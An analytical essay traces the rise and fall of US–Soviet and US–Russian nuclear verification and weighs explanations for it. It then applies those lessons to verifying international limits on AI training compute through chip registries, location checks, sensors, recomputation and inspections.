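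Satellites could not supply that evidence either. In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the US State Department could not determine whether Russia had stayed within 1,550 deployed warheads during 2024. It had high confidence there had been no large-scale breach, but thought Russia was probably close to the limit for much of the year and may at times have exceeded it by a small number. The department had lost the declared totals it had used as a baseline and the right to look under a missile's nose cone. It conceded that inspections and data would not have removed all the uncertainty, and it did not find that Russia's conduct threatened US national security.

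Satellites and other intelligence still showed the United States roughly how large Russia's force was, but it had lost the ability to detect small violations of the treaty's precise limits. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, told the Council on Foreign Relations in *Nukes Without Limits* that inspections had also helped American intelligence understand how Russian forces were organised.

### February 2026

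In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty ended. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that the offer did not include verification. President Donald Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The two countries' promise under New START not to interfere with each other's satellites expired with it.

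Trump said he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that American officials wanted it to cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, which New START had left out, and to address China's growing arsenal. China refused to join disarmament negotiations at this stage. Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, told parliament that Russia would respect the old limits only as long as the United States did. RFE/RL reported that when Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, was asked later that month whether the two countries had quietly agreed to keep to the old limits, he replied, "I know of no such agreement".

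Ten months later the two governments had not begun negotiating a replacement. In September Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said any talks would take a long time because the subject was so complex, according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and pledged a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

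### Counting 128 agreements

The rise and fall of verification is not confined to these two countries. At an April 2026 research event run by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, a team used the centre's database to examine 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sort them into four levels of oversight:

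- Verified compliance: an independent body has access and can confirm what governments report.
- Demonstrated compliance: governments report on themselves and nobody checks.
- Consultation: governments can raise concerns, but no binding mechanism follows.
- No oversight.

The largest group of agreements, about 50 or nearly 40%, has no oversight. Governments made 17 new agreements with verified compliance in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, including New START.

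The team applies its categories loosely. Its examples of verified agreements include the INF Treaty and START I, under which the parties inspected each other without any independent body, and SALT, which had no inspectors. The decade boundaries also affect the counts. Negotiators had hoped to finish New START before START I expired in December 2009, but they signed it in April 2010, so the count for the 2000s is zero instead of one.

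The number of new agreements also does not measure how much inspection was taking place. In the 2000s, inspectors were working under START I and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and more countries were adopting the IAEA's Additional Protocol. Governments that already have a working system have less need to sign a new one, so part of the drop in new agreements after the 1990s may reflect that decade's success.

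Wan and colleagues nevertheless draw the causal conclusion that verification requires "mutual trust at a moment of high mutual vulnerability". Later in the same article, they write that the most durable systems arose when adversaries had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to detect it. This second explanation does not require trust. The count does not show which explanation is right, because the end of the Cold War changed trust, vulnerability and much else within a few years. A better test would compare rivals who were equally vulnerable but trusted each other to different degrees. It would also have to include failed negotiations, which a database of concluded agreements leaves out.

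The figures are more useful as evidence against the idea that experience with verification is enough to produce more of it. If it were, the 17 agreements of the 1990s should have led to more in the following decades. The US–Russian case is stronger evidence because the experience was so long. Inspectors had worked in both countries for most of the 32 years before the pandemic, and their procedures still worked when inspections stopped. No failed inspection led Russia to suspend New START. Inspectors could not have met either of Putin's conditions for returning, which, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, were that the United States end its support for Ukraine and bring Britain and France into arms control talks.

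## Competing explanations of why inspection deepened

Moscow refused for four decades to let American inspectors near its nuclear weapons, admitted them in 1988 and turned them away in 2022. A good explanation of why inspection deepened should also fit the long refusal before it and the reversal after it. Historians and political scientists have offered four main explanations, which lead to different expectations for each period:

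| Explanation | Before 1985 | 1986 to 1991 | After 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated trust and experience | Access grows slowly as each side keeps its word | Inspections build on earlier steps | Access lasts unless someone cheats |
| Political change under Gorbachev | Moscow keeps refusing | Access grows quickly under a new leader | Access depends on later leaders |
| Needs of new limits | Satellites are enough for silos | Inspectors arrive with limits on mobile missiles and warheads | Inspection lasts as long as such limits |
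| Assurance against exposure | Governments refuse where inspectors would see too much | Governments agree once they judge the exposure to be small | Access shrinks if a side gains less from it or fears it more |

The explanations overlap, since a new leader may also be a more trusting one. The cases where they conflict are the most useful for testing them.

### Small steps and costly signals

The usual argument for small steps, as *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* puts it, is that each side can test the other's good faith without risking much. In the early 1960s, the American psychologist Charles Osgood turned this idea into a strategy he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction (GRIT). *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind* (Osgood, 1983) gives ten rules for it.

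Under these rules, a government announces a small conciliatory step and invites its rival to respond in a way it chooses. The government then takes the step on schedule, whatever the rival does. If the rival reciprocates, the next step can be larger. Otherwise, the government keeps taking steps of about the same size. No step may weaken the government's ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack. Under the tenth rule, each step should be as easy to verify as possible. Osgood expected such steps to gradually reduce both sides' suspicion and therefore their resistance to verification.

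Osgood thought the superpowers had tried something like this between June and November 1963. On 10 June Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing in the atmosphere as long as other countries did. Five days later Khrushchev welcomed the move and said he had halted production of strategic bombers. Harvard's Belfer Center reports that Kennedy knew Osgood's book. Russia Matters notes that the two sides neither negotiated these steps in detail nor verified them.

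Relations improved, but Khrushchev became less willing to accept inspection. In July, midway through this exchange, he withdrew his offer of two or three visits a year. Five months is too short for a fair test of a gradual strategy. Still, the episode shows that governments can become friendlier without becoming more open to inspection, especially when they find an agreement that needs no inspectors.

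Another weakness of Osgood's small steps is that a government planning to cheat can safely take them too. The political scientist Andrew Kydd addressed this problem in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) by studying costly signals, which are actions that an untrustworthy state would find too risky to copy. His main result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they will take greater risks to cooperate than untrustworthy states will.

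An example with invented numbers shows why the size of the risk matters. Suppose a trustworthy state would risk losing up to 10 units to secure lasting cooperation, while an untrustworthy one would risk at most 4. Both would make a concession that risks 2 units, so a rival learns nothing from seeing it. Neither would make one that risks 12. Only the trustworthy state would make one that risks 7, so a rival that sees this concession can infer that the state is trustworthy.

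Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for it. But experimenters can fix the payoffs, whereas a government has to guess how much its rival is really risking.

Kydd applied his argument to Gorbachev, whose concessions were often larger than Osgood's rules advised. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting that a deal on intermediate-range missiles wait for an agreement on Reagan's planned missile defences. He then accepted a treaty under which the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. Whether unilateral steps produced the agreements is disputed, and RAND's *Gorbachev and GRIT* asks whether arms control succeeded despite them. If Kydd is right, though, starting with the easiest measure is a poor way to build trust, because it is also the easiest for a cheater to accept.

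### What a clean record proves

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how experience with verification could build confidence. Suppose a government initially thinks its rival is equally likely to be a complier or a cheater. In each round of checks, a complier passes 95% of the time, with failures caused by clerical errors or ambiguous evidence. A cheater passes 70% of the time because the check is weak.

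Each clean round multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36. After *n* clean rounds, the odds that the rival is a complier are therefore:

odds = 1 × (0.95/0.70)ⁿ

The government needs ten clean rounds to reach 95% confidence, which means odds of 19 to 1. After nine rounds the odds are 15.6 to 1, or 94%, and after ten they are 21.2 to 1, or 95.5%.

Now suppose an intrusive check passes cheaters only 20% of the time. Each clean round multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. One clean round brings confidence to 83%, and two bring it to 96%. Intrusive checks can build confidence much faster, provided the rival will accept them before any confidence exists.

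Weak checks also disadvantage an honest rival. It has only a 60% chance of passing ten rounds in a row, compared with 90% for two. If it fails one weak check, the odds that it is complying fall by a factor of six, and it needs about six more clean rounds to restore them.

The calculation assumes that every round gives a fresh chance of catching the cheater. If the hidden missiles are in a warehouse that the checks never cover, a cheater passes as often as a country that complies, and further rounds don't make detection more likely.

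A patient cheater causes a similar problem. It keeps every rule until the stakes rise, so until then it passes 95% of checks, just like a complier. Suppose the government initially thinks its rival has a 50% chance of being a complier, a 40% chance of being an ordinary cheater and a 10% chance of being a patient one. As the rival passes checks, the government can gradually rule out an ordinary cheater, but a complier remains five times as likely as a patient cheater. The government's confidence that its rival is a complier can therefore never rise above five in six, or 83%, however many checks the rival passes and however intrusive they are.

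Intrusive checks still help once the patient cheater starts cheating, because they have an 80% chance of exposing it in each round, compared with 30% for the weak check. But a government that had relaxed its checks because of the clean record would have lost this protection by then.

According to *Trust or verification?* (Wheeler, Baker and Considine, 2016), some officials in Reagan's first administration assumed that the Soviet Union complied only to appear trustworthy and disguise violations elsewhere. Allan Krass, a specialist in verification, pointed out in 1985 that on this assumption verification could never build trust and would only lead to demands for more verification. This helps explain the standstill before 1985. Washington had a great deal of evidence from more than a decade of satellite monitoring, but some of the people judging it did not count good behaviour in Moscow's favour.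 The administration also accused Moscow of violating the 1972 agreements.

The trust explanation accounts for the later reversal no better, since more than 30 years of largely successful inspection did not keep inspectors in Russia. It better accounts for some details of the rapid expansion between 1986 and 1991, when officials reused the INF Treaty's procedures in START I. Experience clearly made inspections easier to carry out, but there is much less evidence that it made governments willing to accept them.

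### Gorbachev, Reagan and the uses of doubt

Wheeler and colleagues think trust was necessary for the INF Treaty, but they trace it to meetings between the leaders rather than to years of monitoring. In their account, Gorbachev began to change his mind about Reagan at their first summit, in Geneva in November 1985, where both pledged not to seek military superiority. After Reykjavik the following year, he told the veteran Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin that he could work with Reagan. Gorbachev's close adviser Anatoly Chernyaev recalled that Gorbachev never again talked about Reagan in private as he had before.

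The concessions also took political courage. The General Staff, the defence ministry and the KGB all opposed the inspections that Gorbachev accepted at the Stockholm conference in 1986. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, repeatedly accused Oleg Grinevsky, the Soviet negotiator, of treason for supporting them. In June 1987 Gorbachev went further and agreed to inspections at the sites where the Soviet Union made and stored its intermediate-range missiles.

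But the evidence that Gorbachev trusted the Americans comes partly from memoirs and interviews, and records from the time show him being more critical of them. In his memoir, he called an April 1987 meeting with George Shultz, the US secretary of state, a milestone. At the meeting, however, he accused the US administration of "very real extortion", and afterwards he told the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's main decision-making body, that Shultz had disappointed him. Two months after the meeting, he made the concession on factories and storage sites. Wheeler and colleagues also treat a leader's willingness to accept vulnerability as the main sign of trust. This makes their argument partly circular, because they use the concessions as evidence of the trust that they say explains them.

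Another objection is that the Soviet economy was so weak that any leader would have had to give way. Wheeler and colleagues accept that economic weakness helped Gorbachev win support at home, but argue that Viktor Grishin or Grigory Romanov, his closest rivals for the leadership in 1985, would probably have been more confrontational. This seems right, because the economy was already in trouble when Soviet negotiators walked out in 1983, so economic pressure could lead to different policies.

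Political change could also have led to inspection without much trust. Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that rivals sign nothing when each is sure the other will cheat. A change of leader or a political crisis makes them less sure, so an agreement becomes worth trying, but only with heavy monitoring because the other side may still cheat. In her account, uncertainty is greatest when a government thinks its rival is equally likely to have strong or weak reasons to cheat, the same odds the Bayes example started from.

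Vaynman uses some of the same facts as Wheeler's team to support the opposite conclusion. By late 1986 Reagan's party had lost control of the Senate, and the Iran–Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran, was weakening him. Wheeler and colleagues argue that this made Gorbachev's concessions riskier, since Reagan might not be able to deliver his side of the bargain, and therefore a better sign of trust. Vaynman argues that American troubles and a new Soviet leadership created doubts on both sides that probably helped make the treaty possible. When Reagan's advisers met him in September 1987 to decide how much verification to demand, they were still arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate.

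Her account fits the demand for strict verification better than one based on trust. It also fits the Moscow Treaty of 2002, which the American government signed when it no longer regarded Russia as an enemy and saw little need for inspectors. Wheeler and colleagues concede that Reagan and Gorbachev needed strict verification to win over suspicious officials in their own governments, so personal trust was not enough even in Wheeler and colleagues' account.

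Political upheaval can't be enough either, because it is common and intrusive treaties are rare. Vaynman counts only about 225 arms control agreements of any kind since 1713. The Soviet Union also changed leaders in 1982 and 1984, and neither change brought inspectors. Gorbachev's beliefs and what he was willing to do mattered, as did the uncertainty his arrival created.

### Weapons that satellites could not count

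The treaties of 1987 and 1991 limited mobile missiles and warheads, which satellites could not count reliably. The new limits explain much of what the inspectors did and where they went.

The difficulty of verifying limits does not explain why inspection deepened when it did. The SS-20 was just as mobile in November 1981, when Reagan first proposed a ban on missiles of its class, as it was in December 1987, when the INF Treaty was signed. Underground tests were also hard to identify in 1963, so the superpowers left them out of that year's test ban treaty. When a limit is hard to check, governments can accept inspectors, choose a different limit, or leave the limit unverified, as the United States and Russia did in the 2002 Moscow Treaty.

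Researchers have also looked for a wider pattern, asking whether governments demand stronger verification for more dangerous weapons. At the Alva Myrdal Centre's research event in April 2026, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, gave 31 agreements a verification-intensity score from 0 to 100. The score combines six features:

- how many verification mechanisms the agreement has
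- how much access inspectors get
- whether inspections happen automatically or can be delayed or refused
- how many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties
- whether the agreement provides for national technical means

The number of mechanisms and the depth of access have the greatest weights, at 2.0 each. Automatic inspections and coverage of the weapon's life have weights of 1.5 each, and the other two features have lower weights. An interactive version lets users adjust the weights and see how the ranking changes.

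| Agreement | Score |
|---|---:|
| START I | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| 2015 Iran nuclear deal | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons tended to have stronger verification, scoring 13.97 points more on average than agreements on low-risk ones, but there were large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention covers some of the most dangerous weapons and scored very low. The Open Skies Treaty, which lets its members fly over one another's territory, scored above the average for high-risk agreements. The team concluded that political conditions explained these exceptions better than danger did, and that the US–Soviet treaties scored highly because both sides had the same incentive and ability to demand strict checks.

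The score is only a rough guide. The team produced it in two days and does not explain how it sorted weapons into high and low risk. The Antarctic Treaty ranks near the bottom even though it lets observers go anywhere at any time, which suggests that the score gives more weight to elaborate systems than to free access. New START scores less than two points below START I, although it dropped the permanent monitors at missile factories. The three highest scores all belong to US–Soviet or US–Russian nuclear treaties, so they cannot show whether the danger of the weapons or the equality of the rivals mattered more.

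### When proof of compliance also helps an enemy

Rivals rarely limit their weapons, in part because each fears that the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that a government could remove that fear by allowing inspections. They argue that governments often refuse because the access that would prove compliance would also expose weaknesses. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it.

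In their model, state A monitors state B, which might secretly arm. In each period B can pay a cost *k* to try, and it succeeds with probability *λ*. A detects the attempt with probability *τ*. An agreement without inspectors, in which A relies on its own satellites and spies, can hold only if:

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

*S* is the value the agreement creates by avoiding an arms race or war, *G* is how much better off B would be if it armed successfully than if A caught and punished it, and *δ* is a number below 1 that discounts the future. The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is its net temptation to cheat.

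With invented values of *δ* = 0.9, *S* = 2, *G* = 5 and *k* = 0.1, A needs at least a 31% chance of detecting B's attempt if the attempt has a 20% chance of success in each period. If B can arm faster and has a 30% chance of success, A needs at least a 56% chance of detecting it. Satellites that detect 40% of attempts would therefore be enough in the first case but not in the second.

For the faster weapon, B would have to admit inspectors. Their presence would also change the payoffs, but this example keeps the required chance of detection at 56% for simplicity. If B can safely allow enough access for a 70% chance, the two sides can agree on any level from 56% to 70%. But if any access giving A more than a 50% chance would also reveal how to destroy B's forces, no level of inspection works for both sides, because the access A needs would endanger B.

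Coe and Vaynman find that without this danger, some level of monitoring will always support an agreement, however tempting it is to cheat. Their explanation differs most sharply from the one based on trust in that the rivals don't have to trust each other.

They find the same problem outside the Cold War. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without using inspectors, because spies could easily see such large ships under construction. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have shown other countries how low its military stocks were. One of those countries was France, which Britain had promised to help defend against Germany.

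Iraq is their example of an agreement that failed at every level of access. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes, but it kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that protected him. The United States was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Inspections thorough enough to convince Washington would also have shown it how Saddam was guarded. American officials were largely unaware that he feared this, and took his refusals as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

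The model could also explain the US–Soviet standstill. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' missiles and bombers, with inspections. Moscow refused, and American officials privately doubted that they could accept such inspections themselves. By 1972 the two governments could count launchers by satellite, so they could limit them without letting inspectors in.

Coe and Vaynman then compare the failed INF talks of 1980 to 1983 with the successful ones of 1985 to 1987, and argue that both sides came to see inspection as less dangerous. In late 1983 the Pentagon asked Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, to look for ways to monitor a missile factory from its gate, and Sandia later built a full-scale demonstration site. American experts also developed the idea of the X-ray scanner later used at Votkinsk, which would reveal little about permitted missiles.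 In Moscow, political leaders decided that the armed forces were mainly hiding waste and incompetence. Akhromeyev warned the Politburo in August 1986 that inspectors would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were, but the politicians overruled him.

The United States dropped its "anywhere, anytime" proposal only in August 1987, later than this comparison suggests. American officials had come to call it the "Fruit Loops" proposal in internal debate, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory. The delay supports the theory in another way, because the United States asked for less access just as relations were improving.

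Of the four explanations, this one covers the most cases, but it still needs Gorbachev to explain the Soviet shift. Soviet missile factories held many of the same secrets in 1987 as in 1983. The scanner reduced what inspectors would learn at one gate, but most of the change in Moscow came from different people judging the same risk. The theory is also easy to apply after the fact because it depends on how dangerous governments believe inspection to be. Whenever talks failed, one can conclude that the danger must have seemed large. Coe and Vaynman guard against this by citing internal documents, but the US record is much fuller than the Soviet one.

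The model also assumes that a government punishes any cheating it detects. The American think tank NIPP (2026), which is sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington tends not to act on violations, to protect the negotiating process. If a rival expects no response, even perfect monitoring will not deter it. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that false alarms also make agreements harder to sustain, because a state that complies may be punished anyway.

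The end of permanent monitoring in 2009 fits this explanation, because by then the monitors exposed Russian production and gave Russia little in return. Russia's suspension of New START in 2023 fits less well. Putin's conditions for returning had nothing to do with what inspectors might see, although information about nuclear bases does become more dangerous to share as relations get worse.

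## 2023 to 2025: researchers translate the sequence to AI

The fear that inspectors will learn too much also shaped the first detailed attempt to apply the nuclear record to AI. In 2023 Baker, then at Stanford University, asked whether governments could verify compliance with rules on training runs that use thousands of specialised chips. He did most of the work as a contractor for OpenAI. He concluded that if governments and companies prepared in advance, the main difficulties would resemble ones that nuclear negotiators had managed.

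### An incomplete system that can grow

Baker reviewed three families of treaties: those that stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, the US–Soviet and US–Russian limits on missiles and warheads, and the test bans. The strongest system in each family came after weaker ones and has no known major failure, but few governments have tested these systems. By Baker's count, only Iran has pursued nuclear weapons while applying the IAEA's Additional Protocol, and Iran denies having pursued them. Under the three US–Russian treaties with inspectors, there was only one accusation of serious secret cheating, over Russia's 9M729 missile.

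Baker advised governments to set up a limited AI system early and give it powers that could grow. The IAEA's history supports this advice better than it supports the general idea that one step leads to the next. The agency could adopt new inspection technology by majority vote, but to inspect more kinds of places it needed the Additional Protocol, which each country had to ratify separately. The lesson is mainly to draft the first agreement so that it can expand. An AI agreement that began with the ten largest data centres could, for example, let a joint commission add smaller ones without a new treaty. Some governments would object, as some did at the IAEA, that a flexible system is also easier to weaken.

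His other, technical condition was that verifiers have a secure and affordable way to check what chips had computed without seeing the developer's model, data or code. The covered warheads of START I were a partial precedent, but Baker found nothing in nuclear arms control that resembled checking software. He relied instead on Yonadav Shavit's proposal, published the same year, to use the chips themselves to verify compliance.

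Baker also estimated the burden of inspecting data centres. Around 2020, the IAEA carried out about 2,900 field inspections a year, and the world had between 100 and 1,000 large data centres. Even with 1,000 data centres, 2,900 inspections would have covered each one almost three times a year. The comparison suggests a manageable workload only if verifiers can ignore small sites.

Since then, Baker has become more cautious about relying on chips to report on themselves. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues, mostly researchers at RAND, judge that the security features in current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust. They propose several other kinds of check, so that an agreement would not depend on those features.

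*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that tools for enforcing US export controls on AI chips could serve as a trial for later international agreements. This would follow Baker's advice to start with something narrow. Because the controls are unilateral, however, the trial could test whether the equipment works but not whether a rival would agree to it.

### A limit of one million chip-days

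Suppose two countries agree to declare every training run that uses more than one million chip-days. A chip-day is one AI chip working for one day, so 10,000 chips would reach the threshold in 100 days. Actual proposals usually count arithmetic operations, because some chips are faster than others, but this example uses chip-days to keep the sums simple.

One country declares 100,000 chips, with 20,000 in each of five data centres. It could cheat by running another 10,000 chips at a secret site, which is the same problem as the missiles in the warehouse, or by using its declared chips for an undeclared run. The missile example had no equivalent of the second method, because a missile that stayed at its declared base was not breaking the limit.

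National technical means might miss the secret site. Analysts recognise data centres from above mainly by their cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts. The cheating country could therefore split its 10,000 chips between two sites, each below the 10-megawatt threshold, and train one model across both. Google has already trained its Gemini models across several data centres. A government determined to cheat would probably pay for the split even if it made the training run 30% more expensive.

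Even when satellites find a data centre, they are unlikely to show whether it contains AI chips. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking the chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. AI is easier to verify than nuclear energy in this respect, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production. Sales records also provide more information than photographs. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (78%) to the companies that owned them. It located facilities containing only 15% of the chips, though it was looking only for large facilities.

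Data exchange would replace these estimates with figures that each country commits to. Each country would list its chips by identifying number, owner and location, and factories would add new chips as they made them. The weak point is accounting for chips that companies bought before the agreement. Washington had the same difficulty with Soviet mobile missiles in the 1980s. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Even 200,000 would be enough for 20 secret clusters of 10,000 chips each.

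Verifiers could check some declared locations without a visit. A server at a known place sends a message to a chip and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. An owner can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so the test can show that a chip is near a server but not that it is far away. The test also depends on a secret key inside the chip, and anyone who extracted the key could have a different machine answer from the declared location.

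Notification would require a government to announce a training run before it starts, giving the place, the date, the number of chips and the planned total computation. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared also require an authority's approval. Radar could detect an unannounced missile launch, but the only outward signs of an unannounced training run are heat and electricity use, which permitted inference also produces. A developer could also stop after 600,000 chip-days, save the model and resume later, so the rule would have to add up all the stages. Notices reveal only the runs that governments choose to announce, but they simplify enforcement because any large run that verifiers discover without a notice is a violation, whatever its purpose.

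On-site inspectors could count chips, check seals and read the identifying numbers of a random sample. If the country had moved 10,000 of its 100,000 declared chips to a secret site, each number they chose would have a 10% chance of belonging to a missing chip. Checking 29 numbers would give them a 95% chance of discovering that at least one chip was missing, and checking 44 would give them a 99% chance, better odds than missile inspectors ever had. But these checks would not reveal anything about chips that the country had never declared, and inspectors could stand beside 10,000 chips during an undeclared run without seeing anything unusual.

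A challenge inspection might also come too late. The IAEA found particles of processed uranium at three undeclared sites in Iran, but Baker knows of no comparable trace that a computation leaves. If the operators had wiped the machines, inspectors might find only chips that should have been on the list.

### Accounting for ten million chip-days

Continuous monitoring could reveal what the declared chips were doing. In its simplest form, cameras and guarded exits would show whether anyone removed chips or changed the cables. Monitors at the chip factories would work much like those at Votkinsk, though many of the factories are in Taiwan.

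To check the computation, verifiers must also account for how the chips were used. Over 100 days, the 100,000 declared chips have ten million chip-days available. Verifiers need to match only nine million of these to permitted work or idle time, because the remaining 10% is too little for a run above the limit.

One way to check the account is to recompute part of the training. During training, the operator regularly saves copies of the model and records the data and code used between one copy and the next. Verifiers choose a random stretch, repeat it on a computer that both sides trust, and compare the result with the next saved copy. The two only have to match approximately, because repeating a computation does not always give exactly the same result. So that both sides can trust the computer, the verifiers supply and guard the chips, and the operator controls how much information can leave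 the room. The 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions solved a similar problem by giving the host a duplicate set of the visitors' equipment to examine.

Recomputation shows that the declared work really happened, but not that the chips did nothing else. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to look for undeclared work:

- Power sensors show whether chips use more electricity, or take longer, than the declared job needs. The estimates are imprecise, so a small run could hide in the margin of error.
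- Network taps copy a sample of the data passing between chips, which verifiers compare with the declared job. The most thorough version requires manufacturers to redesign hardware next to the chips.
- On-chip records are signed logs that the chip keeps of its own activity. They are potentially the most precise, but someone who breaks the chip's security can falsify them. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security certification.

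The taps could also lead to a dispute like the one over encrypted telemetry in SALT II. They are useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the operator shares the key, and operators have good reasons to encrypt valuable data.

Progress in algorithms makes the accounting harder every year. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about three each year. To keep catching equally capable models, the parties would have to lower the limit from one million chip-days to about 111,000 after two years. The share they could leave unexplained would fall from 10% to 1.1%, even if the country installed no more chips.

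### Physical access and unfinished technology

Scher and Thiergart accept that most of these methods are not ready. Their answer is that physical access can often replace immature technology. If chips can't securely report their location, inspectors can count them and install cameras. If no privacy-preserving check exists, inspectors can read the code. In an emergency, operators can switch the chips off while inspectors watch. In November 2024 they estimated how long various measures would take to prepare:

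| Measure | Estimated preparation time |
|---|---|
| Registry of chips, owners and locations | Under 1 year |
| Visits to count and identify chips | Under 1 year |
| Jointly monitored data centre exits | Under 2 years |
| Recognising types of work from power or network readings | Under 2 years |
| Secure monitoring processor added to existing chips | 1 to 3 years |
| Location checks by response time | 2 to 4 years |
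| New chips with stronger built-in security | 2 to 5 years |

Most of these periods begin when engineers start serious work, so a measure that would have taken two years in 2024 could still take two years now. Engineers had built working prototypes of some devices by 2026.

The argument for access depends on governments being willing to grant it. Scher and Thiergart assume worldwide political will comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They also concede that AI code and models could become as sensitive as the locations of nuclear weapons. Letting a rival's inspectors read the code is therefore a clear example of the danger that Coe and Vaynman's model describes.

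A compromise would limit that access to a short period. Inspectors would read the code for a harmless job while recording how much power the chips used. After they left, monitors would check only that later readings matched the recorded pattern. Scher and Thiergart are optimistic that this could work, but they don't know how specific the patterns would be, or how much access inspectors should get when a reading looks wrong.

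Baker and colleagues put more weight on having several independent checks. They divide verification into four tasks: confirming that declared computation happened as described, confirming that it complied with the rules, finding undeclared use of known data centres, and finding secret data centres. Each of their six "layers" is a set of methods that could perform all four tasks by itself if fully developed.

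| Layer | Main weakness or unsolved problem |
|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Nobody has shown that they can resist a government, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Verifiers can't yet prove from the traffic that only the declared work ran |
| Power and other sensors, with recomputation | Operators may be able to invent convincing records, and sensors are imprecise |
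| Whistleblower programmes | They depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | They depend on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The first three layers could probably be circumvented until researchers solved the problems in the table. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each, for example, would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues found that most of these problems were receiving little or no work in early 2025. They list $4.1 million in grants for one family of monitoring devices in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million for related work in 2025.

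The other three layers could start sooner, because they rely on people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. A project of that size would be hard to keep secret. But a government could use a small, carefully vetted team, and if AI systems did more of the engineering, fewer people would need to know about the project.

The two studies agree on much of this but choose different fallbacks. Scher and Thiergart would rely first on inspectors and cameras, while Baker and colleagues expect staff and intelligence agencies to provide the earliest assurance. Although satellite images were the foundation of US–Soviet verification, Baker and colleagues treat them and inspections of suspected sites as supplements, because a government could plausibly evade both.

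Six layers also offer less protection than they might seem to, because a cheater will choose whichever of the four tasks verifiers do worst. If verifiers have a 95% chance of detecting cheating in each of the other three tasks but only a 30% chance of finding a secret data centre, the cheater will build one. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding secret data centres is the first task to become unmanageable as the limit falls. Old, undeclared chips have no taps, sensors or new security features. Purchase records might reveal some of them, but otherwise verifiers would depend mainly on the layers that rely on people to find them.

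### Where the missile comparison fails

INF inspectors could watch a crew blow up an SS-20 and know that the missile was gone. A trained model is a file that is easy to copy, so inspectors who watch one copy being deleted can't know whether others remain. Finding the secret run on day 101 would therefore prove a violation without reversing it. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it, and some small models run on a laptop. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping powerful models in a few guarded data centres from the start, since this may be the only chance to monitor their use. They warn that protecting the files against the most capable governments could take many years.

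Chips also have many more uses than missiles. The monitors at Votkinsk could tell an SS-20 from an SS-25 by the length of one stage, but training and inference have no such outward difference, and an operator might disguise training by running it 20% more slowly. Scher and Thiergart's most practical suggestion is to create a physical difference by dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any code.

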